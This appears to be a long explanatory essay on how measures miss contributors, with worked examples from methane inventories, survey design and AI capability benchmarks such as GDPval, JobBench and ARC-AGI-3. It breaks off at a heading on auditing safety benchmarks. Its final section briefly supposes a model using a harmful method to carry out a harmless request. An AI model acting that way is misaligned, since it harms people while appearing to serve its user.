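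Fitzpatrick explains in *The Meaning of Content Validity* that experts usually judge how well each item matches the part of the domain it was written for, and how well the items together represent that part. If an algebra test covers linear algebra and logarithms but not trigonometry, its total score is weaker evidence of overall skill in algebra. Fitzpatrick adds that experts who study only the questions learn nothing about how people answer them, so she would call the result "content representativeness" rather than a form of validity.

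In 1975, Charles Lawshe proposed a way to put a number on such judgements. Each member of a panel says whether an item is essential, and the *content validity ratio* (CVR), as *Calculating CVR* gives it, is

CVR = (nₑ − N/2) / (N/2)

where nₑ is the number of experts who call the item essential and N is the number who rated it. The ratio is 1 if all of them do, 0 if half do and −1 if none do. Lawshe also published minimum values to guard against agreement by chance. For a panel of ten the minimum was 0.62, so an item with nine votes (0.8) passed and an item with eight (0.6) did not.

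The panel votes only on the items it is given. Ten lighting engineers could call every lamp question essential and give the survey a perfect average of 1, even if it had no question about heating. The ratio separates necessary questions from unnecessary ones but does not identify missing facets, according to the website Statistics By Jim. The council could also ask the panel what is missing, but lighting engineers might well suggest another lighting question, such as one about garden lights, rather than one about heating.

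Agreement between experts is reassuring only if they could have made different mistakes. If each of ten experts independently has a 30% chance of overlooking heating, the chance that all ten overlook it is about six in a million. But if they all learned from the same textbook, and there is a 30% chance that it omits heating, the chance that they all overlook it is still 30%, and it would be the same for a panel of a hundred. Recruiting people from another trade, or having two panels draw up their lists separately, therefore helps more than adding members of the same profession.

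The outside list may also have the same gap as the instrument. Comparing the old crime survey with the offences in its own headline total would not have revealed the gap, because fraud was missing from both.

### Estimating every contributor roughly

Once there is a list, researchers can put an approximate size on everything in it before they measure anything precisely. Countries do this when they compile greenhouse gas inventories, because they can't afford the best methods for every source. Goodwin, Paciornik and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Choice and Identification of Key Categories*, describe the procedure recommended by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. It is called *key category analysis*. Compilers estimate each category, using simple methods where they have to, and calculate its share:

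share of a category = size of the category / sum of the sizes of all categories

Compilers sort the categories from largest to smallest and add up their shares of the total until the sum reaches 95%. The categories in that sum are "key", and compilers should generally use more accurate methods for them and check them more carefully.

An adviser to the council might guess that a typical household uses 10,000 kWh a year for heating, 2,500 for hot water, 2,000 for appliances, 400 for cooking and 300 for lighting. Heating, hot water and appliances make up 95% of this energy use, so the survey should ask about them in detail. The guesses can be rough. Even if heating actually uses half as much as guessed and lighting twice as much, heating still uses eight times as much energy as lighting. Researchers who design food questionnaires start from thousands of detailed diet records and use the ranking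 to shorten a list of foods. The IPCC procedure requires far less data, and inventory compilers use it to decide where to collect more.

The IPCC also has compilers rank categories by their contribution to the trend:

trend score = |change in the category| / |change in the national total|

If a category grows from 1 to 4 million tonnes while the national total grows from 100 to 104 million, it makes up less than 4% of the current total, so a ranking by level could easily leave it below the cutoff. But its score is 0.75, because it accounts for 3 of the 4 million tonnes of growth. Where the data allow, compilers also keep emissions separate from removals, such as the carbon that forests absorb, because the two could otherwise nearly cancel and make a large category look small.

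The result depends on how compilers draw the categories. If they split an important source into many small ones, each may fall below the cutoff, much as canned fruit did in the Singapore food list. Categories can also cross the cutoff from year to year, so Goodwin and colleagues advise compilers to examine those between 95% and 97% closely and check whether they were key in earlier years.

A more serious limitation is that each share is calculated from the total of the listed categories only. Goodwin and colleagues warn that the analysis does not give correct results if the inventory is incomplete, because a missing category may itself be key. They suggest checking the inventory of a country in similar circumstances and making a preliminary estimate for any category missing from one's own. This check can't reveal a source that both countries have overlooked.

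### Comparing the parts with an independent total

If the quantity is a sum, researchers can sometimes measure the total directly, without adding up the parts. The council could compare its survey with electricity and gas meter readings. A large gap shows that something is wrong, even if nobody has thought of the missing contributor.

Methane from American oil and gas is a well-studied case. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimates it largely by adding up typical emissions from individual components and operations. Alvarez, Zavala-Araiza and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain*, used measurements of whole sites, mostly taken downwind, and scaled them up to the country. These are their results for 2015, in millions of tonnes:

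| Part of the supply chain | Site measurements | EPA inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 7.6 | 3.5 |
| Gathering | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Processing | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Transmission and storage | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Local distribution | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Oil refining and transport | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Total | 13 | 8.1 |

The total from site measurements is 63% higher than the total in EPA's inventory, and production accounts for about four-fifths of the gap. The figures for local distribution and refining match exactly because Alvarez and colleagues copied them from the inventory, so the match is not evidence that EPA got them right.

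They also compared their estimates with ones based on methane concentrations in the air over nine production areas that together supply about a third of the country's gas. The results differed by 11% on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −17% to 41%. The two methods agree within their margins of error, but the interval is wide enough to allow a sizeable difference. Methane in the air also comes from coal mines and other sources, so researchers have to subtract those, and any error in the subtraction changes the oil and gas total by the same amount.

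The size of a gap doesn't show what caused it. Alvarez and colleagues considered whether EPA's figures for individual components were outdated, but an inventory of production sites that used newer figures came within about 10% of EPA's. They think the gap most likely arose because EPA's measurements undersampled malfunctioning equipment. Researchers also need a company's permission to measure components on its site. Companies with cleaner sites may be more willing to give it, and workers may fix problems before the researchers arrive.

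The inventory could therefore have missed emissions without missing a whole category. It included production sites, but its figures for their typical emissions were probably based too often on equipment in good order. An expert who checked the inventory against a list of equipment could have found nothing missing.

An aerial survey with infrared cameras, which Alvarez and colleagues cite, found large plumes at about 4% of some 8,000 production sites. Hatches and vents on storage tanks accounted for 90% of the sightings. The survey did not detect pneumatic controllers or equipment leaks, the two largest sources in EPA's inventory, presumably because each one emits too little for the cameras to pick up. Relying on the cameras alone would therefore also have left out large contributors, but different ones.

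### How much comes from a few large leaks

Researchers disagree about how much of the methane comes from a few very large leaks. Sherwin and colleagues (2024) combined about a million aerial measurements of sites in six American regions and used simulations to add emissions too small for the aircraft to detect. They estimated that losses ranged from 0.75% of gas production in a gas-rich region to 9.63% in a rapidly growing oil region. Theirs is one of several studies that attribute a large part of total emissions to a small percentage of sites.

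Williams, Omara and colleagues (2025), in *Small emission sources in aggregate disproportionately account for a large majority of total methane emissions*, used 1,901 ground measurements and reached a different conclusion. They estimated that production through transmission and storage emitted 14.6 million tonnes of methane in 2021. Facilities emitting less than 100 kg an hour, the threshold for a "super-emitter" event in EPA's 2024 rules, accounted for 70% of this. Facilities at or above the threshold accounted for the other 30%, with a range of 14% to 40% across the production regions.

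The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because a site classed as small can still emit far more than average. The figures in Alvarez and colleagues imply that an average production site emits about 1.5 kg an hour. A site emitting 50 kg an hour counts towards the 70%, yet emits more than thirty times the average. A small percentage of sites could therefore produce most of the methane even if few of them reach 100 kg an hour.

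Each method also has gaps that affect this share. If one site in 10,000 has an enormous leak, a random sample of 1,901 sites has an 83% chance of including none of them. Williams and colleagues also removed some short-lived large releases that they could identify. But they report broad agreement with several aerial surveys, which makes a large omission less likely. Some satellites can detect a single source only if it emits at least about 200 kg an hour. Williams and colleagues estimate that facilities above that level account for only about a fifth of the total.

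Later comparisons with official figures also found gaps, but their sizes vary widely. *Methane emissions from US low production oil and natural gas well sites* reports that EPA later lowered its estimate for 2015, which widened the difference from 60% to 70%. In *Colorado's oil and gas industry is vastly underestimating methane emissions*, Oldham reports that an aerial campaign by university researchers and the state's health department found that companies in Colorado undercounted emissions from production sites by a factor of at least two. Environmental Defense Fund's *New Data Show U.S. Oil & Gas Methane Emissions* reports that 2023 flights over 12 regions, which produce about 70% of the country's onshore oil and gas, found emissions more than four times EPA's estimate.

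That factor of four doesn't apply to the national total, because the flights covered only production regions and the comparison used EPA's estimates for those regions. Four times EPA's 2015 figure would be about 32 million tonnes, more than double what Williams and colleagues estimated. The 2018 and 2025 studies did not come from wholly separate teams, since staff from the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, contributed to both.

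Comparisons of loss rates between regions also need care. Johnson, Conrad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Methane by the Numbers* that a loss rate attributes all the methane to gas, even where the same wells produce oil. A field that sells a lot of oil and very little gas can have a very high loss rate even if it emits little methane for the energy it supplies. This may explain part of the difference between 0.75% and 9.63%.

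Researchers can detect a methane leak without knowing who is responsible for it. National Herald's *Satellite analysis identifies US as 'super-emitters' of planet-heating methane* describes a University of California study that found 1,097 plumes in three regions between January 2025 and June 2026. The researchers could name a potentially responsible operator for only about a third of them.

### Asking open questions

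Open questions can help identify what accounts for a gap. Researchers ask people what else they did, ate or experienced, sort the answers into groups and add the important groups to the fixed list. Open questions work best before people see the list, because someone who has just answered ten questions about lamps will probably think of another lamp. People who tested the Swiss food questionnaire named missing foods after seeing the list, but they might have thought of more without it.

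A fixed questionnaire often has an "other" category, which can hide a large contributor. If "other" makes up 15% of the energy a survey records, and heated swimming pools account for two-thirds of that, pools account for 10% of the total and need their own question. Similarly, the IPCC advises compilers who are splitting up a key category to pay special attention to subcategories that together contribute more than 60% of it. Tracking "other" over time is also useful, since a new contributor may appear there years before anyone revises the form.

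People can report only what they notice and consider relevant. A tenant whose heating is included in the rent may never think of it as energy use. The number of people who mention something is also a poor guide to how much it contributes. Fifty people may mention phone chargers and only one may mention a swimming pool, although the pool uses far more energy than all the chargers combined.

### Estimating the share of unseen types

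Researchers can also use a list of recorded events to estimate how much it has missed. The statistician I. J. Good published a rule for this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Let N be the number of recorded events and n₁ the number of types that occur exactly once. The share of future events that will belong to types not yet on record is then roughly

unseen share ≈ n₁ / N

Suppose a factory has recorded 200 accidents, and 30 of them are each the only one of its type, such as a single burn from a particular machine. The estimate is that about 15% (30/200) of future accidents will be of types not yet recorded.

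To see why this works, take each accident out of the log in turn and check whether the other 199 include one of the same type. They don't for exactly 30 accidents. Someone who had seen the other 199 would therefore have met a new type in 30 cases out of 200. More formally, if type i has probability pᵢ, the expected value of n₁/N is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(N − 1)

Each term is the probability that a given accident is of type i multiplied by the probability that none of the other N − 1 accidents is.

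The rule assumes the events are independent random draws from the same population as future events. If workers never report back injuries, back injuries can't appear in the log even once, and the estimate leaves them out. If the factory installs new machines, the old log is of little use for predicting the accidents they will cause. Likewise, a Good-Turing estimate from the food records in Bangladesh would not have applied to the mango season.

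The estimate also depends on how finely people classify events. If the factory counted all burns as one type, many of the singletons would disappear and the estimate would fall, although the accidents would be the same.

The 15% is a share of events, not of harm. If an accident of a known type costs $1,000 on average and one of a new type costs $20,000, new types will cause 78% of the losses. If an accident of a new type costs only $100, new types will cause less than 2%. The singleton count can't distinguish these cases.

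### Examining the largest disagreements

When researchers have both a score and an outcome for the same people, they can predict each person's outcome from the score, then investigate the people whose actual outcomes were furthest above or below the prediction.

This would work well in the block of flats where one household in ten charges an electric car. If the council asked about heating and appliances but not cars, and then compared the answers with the meter readings, flats with an electric car would use 4,500 kWh a year more than predicted and the others 500 kWh less. The tenth of flats with the largest excess would be exactly those with an electric car, and a few visits would probably reveal the chargers.

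But if the council left out heating and asked about appliances and cars, it would find no disagreements. Every flat gets 6,000 kWh of heat, so the prediction would fit perfectly once it included a constant of 6,000. The council would notice the missing 71% only if it asked what that constant stood for. A missing contributor can also be partly hidden if it correlates with an included one. In the invented example about childhood distress, the coefficient for abuse absorbed part of the effect of bullying, which made the remaining disagreements smaller.

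Mistakes, such as a misread meter, are also more common among extreme cases. A researcher who visits only the flats with the largest excess will find something unusual in most of them. The researcher should therefore also visit some flats where the prediction was accurate, and then test any explanation on new cases.

### Calculating whether an omission could change the order

Sometimes nobody can measure the missing part, but it is still possible to work out whether it could change the conclusion. If A scores d points above B, then

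total of A − total of B = d + (omitted part of A − omitted part of B)

The order of two cases reverses only if the omitted part of the lower-scoring case exceeds that of the higher-scoring case by more than the gap between their scores. On the lamp questionnaire, household B scored 400 kWh above household A, but A used 10,000 kWh more for heating, so the order reversed. By contrast, the fall in crime since 1995 was too large for the fraud missing from the old figures to reverse.

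A minimum coverage share can also bound each person's total. If a measure covers at least 80% of everyone's total, someone who scores 70 has a total of at most 70/0.8 = 87.5, so they must rank below someone who scores 100, whose total is at least 100. Someone who scores 85 could have a total of 106, so they might rank above or below the person who scores 100. In general, the order is certain if the lower score divided by the higher one is less than the minimum coverage share. If the scores contain other errors, the gap has to be larger.

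The calculation is only as reliable as the limit set on the omitted part, which researchers have to justify without having measured that part. They can avoid choosing a limit by calculating how large the omitted difference would have to be to change the conclusion, then judging whether a difference that large is plausible. Both approaches need a common unit for the measured and omitted parts. An exam score doesn't provide one, so someone must first decide how many points the missing topics would be worth.

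| Method | Data needed | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Expert mapping | An outside description of the domain and a varied panel | Anything missing from both the description and the experts' training |
| Key category analysis | A rough size for every listed contributor | Contributors not on the list |
| Independent total | A separate measurement of the whole | The cause of the gap, and errors common to both totals |
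| Open questions and "other" | Free answers or records that people can sort again | Anything respondents don't notice or mention |
| Good-Turing estimate | A random sample of events sorted into types | Severity, and events that can't enter the sample |
| Largest disagreements | A score and an outcome for the same cases | Contributors that are equal for everyone or closely follow included ones |
| Reversal bound | A score gap and a limit on the omitted part | What the omitted part is, and whether the limit is right |

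## AI capability benchmarks and the work people do

Companies usually publish benchmark scores when they release an AI model, and many readers take high scores as a sign that the model can do much of the work people do for pay. That work can be added up in hours or pay, and a set of benchmarks can leave out large parts of the total. The benchmarks that most resemble work test *agents*, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps, for instance by operating a web browser or editing files.

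### Matching benchmark tasks to occupations

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the American labour market. The paper uses O*NET, a US government database that describes what people do in 1,016 occupations. From this it divides work into 23 job families, such as management and legal work, and, separately, into 41 skills, such as getting information and working with computers.

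They then gave GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, the instructions for 10,288 of the benchmark tasks and asked it to name every part of the two outlines that each task involved. To save money, they sampled the larger benchmarks, drawing tasks in batches of five and stopping once new batches added almost nothing to the range of work covered. One task can belong to several fields, which is probably why the counts by field add up to 19,179.

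The table shows three of the fields. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, a summary of the study, gives the number of tasks, the number of workers and the total pay. The employment shares are May 2024 figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| Field | Benchmark tasks | Share of tasks | Workers | Share of employment | Total pay per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 8,622 | 45% | 5.2 million | 3.4% | $564 billion |
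| Office and administrative support | 3,186 | 17% | 18.2 million | 11.8% | $870 billion |
| Management | 676 | 3.5% | 11.0 million | 7.1% | $1,326 billion |

Computer work has 27 times as many benchmark tasks per worker as management, and 30 times as many per dollar of pay. Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to convenience, since programming tasks are easy to specify and a computer can check the answers. They add that it may matter less than it seems to, because people in many other fields use software, and an agent that programs well could speed up their work too.

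Some of the paper's percentages don't fit its own counts. Wang and colleagues put computer and mathematical work at 7.6% of employment, and their project page, *AI Agents for Human Work*, leads with the claim that 92.4% of employment lies elsewhere. But if the 5.2 million people in computer and mathematical work were 7.6% of the workforce, the United States would have only 68 million workers, less than half the real number. The official share was 3.4%, and was still 3.4% a year later, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025* (2026). The 7.6% figure therefore understates the imbalance.

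Another discrepancy works the other way. The paper's text puts management at 1.4% of the tasks, but 676 out of 19,179 is 3.5%. The text also puts legal work at 0.3% and architecture and engineering at 0.7%. If the legal and engineering figures are too low by the same factor, the true shares would be about 0.75% and 1.75%, very close to the 0.8% and 1.7% of Americans who work in these fields. The claim that benchmarks neglect management holds with either figure, but the claims about lawyers and engineers may not.

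### What counts as covered

Wang and colleagues report that the 43 benchmarks together cover 56.5% of work domains (13 of 23 job families) and 85.4% of skills (35 of 41). A family seems to count as covered if at least one task falls into it, so management, with 676 tasks, counts as much as computer work, with 8,622. The number of workers in a family makes no difference either. These percentages therefore differ from the coverage share in the lamp survey, where heating counted for more than lighting because it used more energy.

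The findings on skills need a similar adjustment. A large proportion of the benchmark tasks involve getting information or working with computers. The paper reports that these two skills account for less than 5% of employment when each occupation is weighted by how important the skill is to it, although the separate figures, 3.1% and 2.4%, add up to 5.5%. The average share across the 41 skills is 2.4%, so neither skill is below average. The complete absence of some skills is more telling. The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding* reports that working with computers has 6,840 tasks, while guiding and motivating subordinates has none.

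The shares by field also depend on how the tasks were sampled. Wang and colleagues took 300 of the 16,833 tasks in a benchmark of workplace software, and all 300 tasks in another benchmark. They took 860 from ColBench, a programming benchmark, more than from any other. If they had counted every task, or weighted benchmarks by how often developers use them, the shares would have been different, though it's hard to say in which direction.

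Annotators who checked the model's classifications agreed with about nine in ten of them. According to the main text, two annotators checked 90 tasks, but according to the appendix, three annotators checked 20 tasks from each benchmark. At least in the appendix's version, they graded the model's answers instead of classifying the tasks themselves, which makes agreement more likely. Most disagreements came from vague instructions. For example, "Build a music recommendation system" could be media work or programming. If the model tends to choose programming in such cases, that would inflate what is already the largest field. Still, errors in a tenth of the cases could hardly produce a 27-fold difference.

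The study provides less evidence about physical work. Only two of its benchmarks cover such work, because most robot tests consist of movements such as grasping, which do not correspond to an occupation's tasks. Wang and colleagues also left out benchmarks that require a single answer, and they note that many fields with few agent tasks are well represented in those benchmarks.

### Defining what a benchmark measures

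A benchmark can also be too narrow to measure the ability named in its title. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched 46,114 articles that six leading conferences published between 2018 and 2024, and found 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. A team of 29 experts then answered 21 questions about each of the 445 articles.

About 78% of the articles defined what they meant to measure. Of those definitions, 48% were contested, meaning the field has several competing definitions or no clear one. In 61% of cases the ability was a composite of several others. Being a good agent, for instance, includes recognising what the user wants and producing output in the right format. With a composite ability, an author could test a few components and report the result under the name of the whole, but the 61% does not measure how many benchmarks left something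 out. Bean and colleagues recommend that authors name the parts they exclude and measure each component separately.

Many benchmark authors choose tasks for convenience. They used only readily available data for 12% of the benchmarks and some for another 27%. Only 17% of the benchmarks used random sampling from a defined set of possible tasks. The review uses the AIME, an American mathematics competition, to illustrate how convenience can leave a skill untested. The AIME forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. Doing well on it does not show that a language model can handle large numbers, which are difficult for such models.

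Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 53% of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. These percentages are approximate because two reviewers who read the same 46 articles agreed only moderately (an average kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The sample ends in 2024, before most benchmarks of professional work appeared.

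### GDPval and selection by pay

OpenAI used economic statistics to choose the occupations in its benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first selected the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). In each sector, they then took the five occupations with the highest total wages among those in which at least 60% of tasks were digital. A language model classified the tasks, and the researchers weighted them by relevance, importance and frequency.

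GDPval covers 44 occupations whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 30 for each occupation, and OpenAI has published 220 of them. Other professionals compare the model's work with a human expert's without being told which is which. In Wang and colleagues' results, GDPval covers more skills than any other benchmark, and no benchmark covers more job families.

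The method resembles contribution analysis, which keeps the largest sources of a nutrient until they supply 90% of intake, but it sets no target share of pay. The $3 trillion is only slightly more than the $2.8 trillion earned in the three fields in the table above, which employ 22% of American workers. If $3 trillion were 90% of all pay, the other 78% of workers would earn less than $5,000 a year on average. Patwardhan and colleagues restrict the benchmark to digital work, so it shouldn't be expected to cover 90% of all pay, but the method doesn't guarantee any particular share of pay for digital work either.

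Taking five occupations from every sector can also include small contributors and leave out larger ones. Suppose six digital occupations in one sector earn $100, $90, $80, $70, $60 and $50 billion, and five in another earn $20, $15, $10, $5 and $4 billion. The rule keeps the $4 billion occupation and drops the $50 billion one. Contribution analysis would rank all eleven together and add the $50 billion occupation before any from the second sector. The 5% threshold also depends on how statisticians divide the economy into sectors.

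Once an occupation is included in the benchmark, its total pay no longer affects the score, because every occupation has the same number of tasks. If a model succeeds at 40% of the tasks in an occupation whose workers earn $90 billion in total and at 90% in one whose workers earn $10 billion, the unweighted average is 65%, while the average weighted by pay is 45%. A food questionnaire does weight its answers, multiplying each one by the amount of the nutrient in the food.

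The omissions within each occupation are probably more important. GDPval excludes manual work and any task that requires communication with other people, proprietary software, personal data or a lot of unwritten knowledge. An occupation can be up to 40% non-digital and still count in full towards the $3 trillion. Each task also comes with all the information needed to do it, whereas people at work often have to find out what the task is. When Patwardhan and colleagues provided less context, performance got worse. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval and two similar benchmarks. They expect progress on these benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness, but argue that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

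### Why pay is a disputable weight

Researchers can add the iron in beans to the iron in liver because both are iron. Different kinds of work can be added together by pay, but pay measures the price of labour. One million people on $30,000 a year earn as much in total as 200,000 people on $150,000, so weighting by pay counts the two occupations equally, although one has five times as many workers. Caring for a relative at home is unpaid and therefore gets no weight. For a study of employment, it would be better to count workers. A study of how fast AI could speed up its own development should give a great deal of weight to the small number of people who design AI systems, whatever they earn.

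Workers might prefer a different weighting. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) based *JobBench* on a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated how much they would like to hand each of their duties over to AI. They chose occupations with an average above 3 on a scale from 1 to 5 and ranked these by total wages, which left 35 occupations and 130 tasks, half of them in an easier set. Pay still affects the selection, but it can't bring in a duty that workers want to keep. For reporters, GDPval has the model edit an article from a packet of sources that someone else has collected. Reporters most wanted help with checking facts, so in JobBench the model has to compare water-quality data from several years and agencies.

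For JobBench, Li and colleagues ran each candidate task with several agents and kept it only if the runs together met more than 90% of the scoring criteria. This removes tasks with faulty criteria, but it also removes any task beyond current agents, so the scores are higher than they would be on everything workers want to hand over. Deleting survey items to raise Cronbach's alpha has a similar effect. In that case too, a sensible quality check changes what the measure covers.

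*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses real freelance projects. According to the page on the index by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, it has 240 projects from 23 domains, representing over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000. The work includes architecture, graphic design, video, audio and data analysis, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). These are genuine assignments at market prices, but only of the kind that a client can describe to a stranger and pay for on delivery, and few companies hire managers that way.

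A newer benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, started from the official list of 867 American occupations, kept the work that people do on computers and added two new fields related to AI. Starting from an outside list is a good way to find work that earlier benchmarks left out. Manufacturing is one of GDPval's nine sectors, though, so Snorkel AI, a data company involved in the new benchmark, overstates the gap when it says that earlier benchmarks had no manufacturing at all.

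Recent scores of leading models vary widely across the four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What the score means | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Share of comparisons in which experts rate the model's work at least as good as a human expert's | 84.9% (OpenAI's GPT-5.5) |
| Agents' Last Exam | Share of tasks passed | 45.9% (Google's Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| JobBench, harder set | Weighted share of groups of criteria met in full | 45.9% (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7) |
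| Remote Labor Index | Share of projects at least as good as a paid professional's | 15.8% (Anthropic's Fable 5) |

The models were released at different times. OpenAI reported the GDPval score in April 2026, while Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* includes GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship since September, at 42.6%. The July figure for the Remote Labor Index comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. It equals 38 of the 240 projects, or 15.8%, though The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1%. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025.

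### One general ability behind the scores?

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, which gives benchmark builders a good reply to this criticism. If a single general ability causes all the scores, the benchmarks are indicators of that ability, and leaving out management makes the result somewhat less precise but does not bias it.

Researchers test this idea with *factor analysis*, which looks for a few unobserved variables that could explain the correlations between many scores. With one such variable, and everything scaled to a variance of 1, the model is

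score on benchmark b = λ_b × general ability + a part specific to b

where λ_b, the loading, is the correlation between the benchmark and the general ability. David Ilić, in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023), analysed 1,232 models on one leaderboard and 88 on another, and found a single factor that accounted for 85% of the variance. Burnell and colleagues, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that three factors fitted better, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

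Even on the stronger result, the argument depends on untested abilities loading on the factor about as heavily as the tested ones. If the factor explains 85% of the variance in every benchmark, the loadings are about 0.92, and any two benchmarks correlate at 0.92 × 0.92 = 0.85. By the same conversion as for the lamp survey, scores on one benchmark would put about 82% of pairs of models in the right order on the other. If negotiation is untested and its loading is only 0.3, its correlation with any of these benchmarks falls to 0.28 and the share of correctly ordered pairs to 59%. A factor analysis estimates loadings only for the tests included in it, and these were mostly questions about short texts.

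The JobBench results allow a more relevant check. Li and colleagues ran 14 models in their developers' own software, Claude Code for Anthropic's models and Codex for OpenAI's. Across the 14 models, scores on computer and mathematical work correlated at 0.78 with scores on management. That is high for two groups of perhaps ten tasks each, and it would probably be higher with more tasks. So a benchmark of computer work would have ranked these models fairly accurately on management, the field that benchmarks neglect. But it would have overestimated their management scores, which averaged 21%, compared with 31% on computer work.

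The correlation also depends on comparing strong models with weak ones. Among the five models with the highest overall scores, it is only 0.46. Five models are too few for a reliable estimate, but we would expect a drop when general ability varies less. People choosing a model usually choose between the best ones. The ranking for a single occupation can also be quite different from the overall ranking. On the JobBench website, GPT-5.4 has a higher overall score than GPT-5.2, but on the tasks for human resources specialists it scores 56% and GPT-5.2 scores 88%. That difference may be noise, since there are only about two tasks per occupation.

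### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses a similar idea to combine scores from many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. This solves a practical problem. Developers stop using old benchmarks when models approach 100%, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have hardly any tests in common. The index treats every score as the result of the model's ability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

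expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When ability C equals difficulty D, the expected score is 50%. The slope α determines how quickly the score rises as C passes D. Examiners use equations like this to compare pupils who took different exams.

A new benchmark can be placed on the scale using models that already have a value. Suppose models at 140 and 150 score 20% and 50% on it. Its difficulty is then 150, and its slope is 0.139, since this gives 20% for a model ten points lower. If a later model is tested only on this benchmark and scores 90%, the equation gives it a value of about 166, which can be compared with the values of models never tested on the benchmark. In practice Epoch fits all the values at once, so none of them depends on a single score. Benchmarks on which every model scores close to 0% or 100% add little, because a wide range of difficulties would fit those scores.

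If the equation holds, a model with a higher C has the higher expected score on every benchmark, including ones it has not taken. That is why the index can support rankings. The expected level, however, depends on D. Here are two models on three invented kinds of work, all with the slope from the example:

| Difficulty of the work | Model at 150 | Model at 160 |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 94% | 98% |
| 155 | 33% | 67% |
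| 190 | 0.4% | 1.5% |

The models rank in the same order in every row, but their scores range from near zero to near perfect. Someone who knows only that the models are at 150 and 160 can't tell which row applies to management or legal work until researchers test the models on tasks from that field. The numbers on the scale are also arbitrary. Adding ten points to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions, so a value of 150 doesn't correspond to any share of human work.

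Published scores show the same pattern. These four models have results on both JobBench and the Remote Labor Index:

| Model | JobBench, harder set | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11.4% | 1.25% |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.3% | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.7% | 4.17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 42.7% | 6.3% |

The two benchmarks rank the models identically, which would happen by chance only once in 24 times. But the JobBench scores are 7 to 14 times as high as the Remote Labor Index scores, so no single factor converts one to the other. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, the JobBench score rose by about a quarter, while the Remote Labor Index score rose to two and a half times its earlier value. Scoring explains part of these differences, because JobBench gives credit for parts of a task and the Remote Labor Index does not. The software around the models also differed.

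### ARC-AGI-3

All of those benchmarks consist of work with documents and files. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, instead puts a model into small game-like environments without explaining the rules. Humans can solve all of the environments. After the benchmark's release in March 2026, the best score the foundation reported for a leading model was 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. The same model led the Remote Labor Index at the time and scored 36.7% on JobBench, so its rank and scores on professional tasks did not predict its almost complete failure on ARC-AGI-3.

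By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The 0.50% in March therefore did not reflect a lasting limit. The rise is consistent with a general ability that grew until it passed the benchmark's difficulty, but the equation could not have predicted it, because almost every score in March was too close to zero to show how far the difficulty exceeded the models' ability.

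The size of the jump is also hard to interpret. With the slope in the invented example, going from 0.50% to 62.7% would take a gain of about 42 points on the ability scale, more than four times the gap between the models in the table of invented scores. Either ARC-AGI-3 has a much steeper slope, or models improved more at this kind of task than at others, perhaps because developers had begun to work on it. Scores from many models between the two extremes would help distinguish these explanations.

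On the same day in September, the ARC Prize Foundation also tested GPT-6 Astra with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, and it scored 99.9%. Other models did not have those features, so the 62.7% score is fairer for a ranking. The 99.9% score is more relevant to someone who wants to know what GPT-6 Astra can do with the best available software.

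## AI safety benchmarks and the sources of harm

Developers also publish benchmark scores as evidence that a model is safe. Such a claim is about how much harm the model will cause or help people cause, which nobody can look up the way they can look up hours or pay.

Safety benchmarks commonly test one of four things. Researchers test refusals by sending the model harmful requests and counting how many it turns down. Bias tests such as BBQ use questions about short texts that don't reveal which of two people did something, and a biased model picks the person who fits a stereotype. TruthfulQA tests for false statements with 790 questions that invite common misconceptions. Other benchmarks test for dangerous knowledge in subjects such as virology and hacking, where a low score is reassuring.

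Each score supports a narrow claim. A model that refuses 99% of the harmful requests in a test will probably refuse most similar requests from users. But the score doesn't show whether the model will use a harmful method to carry out a harmless request. People who see good scores on all four kinds of test may still conclude that the model will cause little harm of any kind.

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that high scores on safety benchmarks often reflect general capability. A more capable model makes fewer factual mistakes, so it scores better on truthfulness, but it may also be better at breaking into computers. A benchmark that covers only truthfulness could therefore rank the more dangerous model as safer.

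### An audit of six benchmarks

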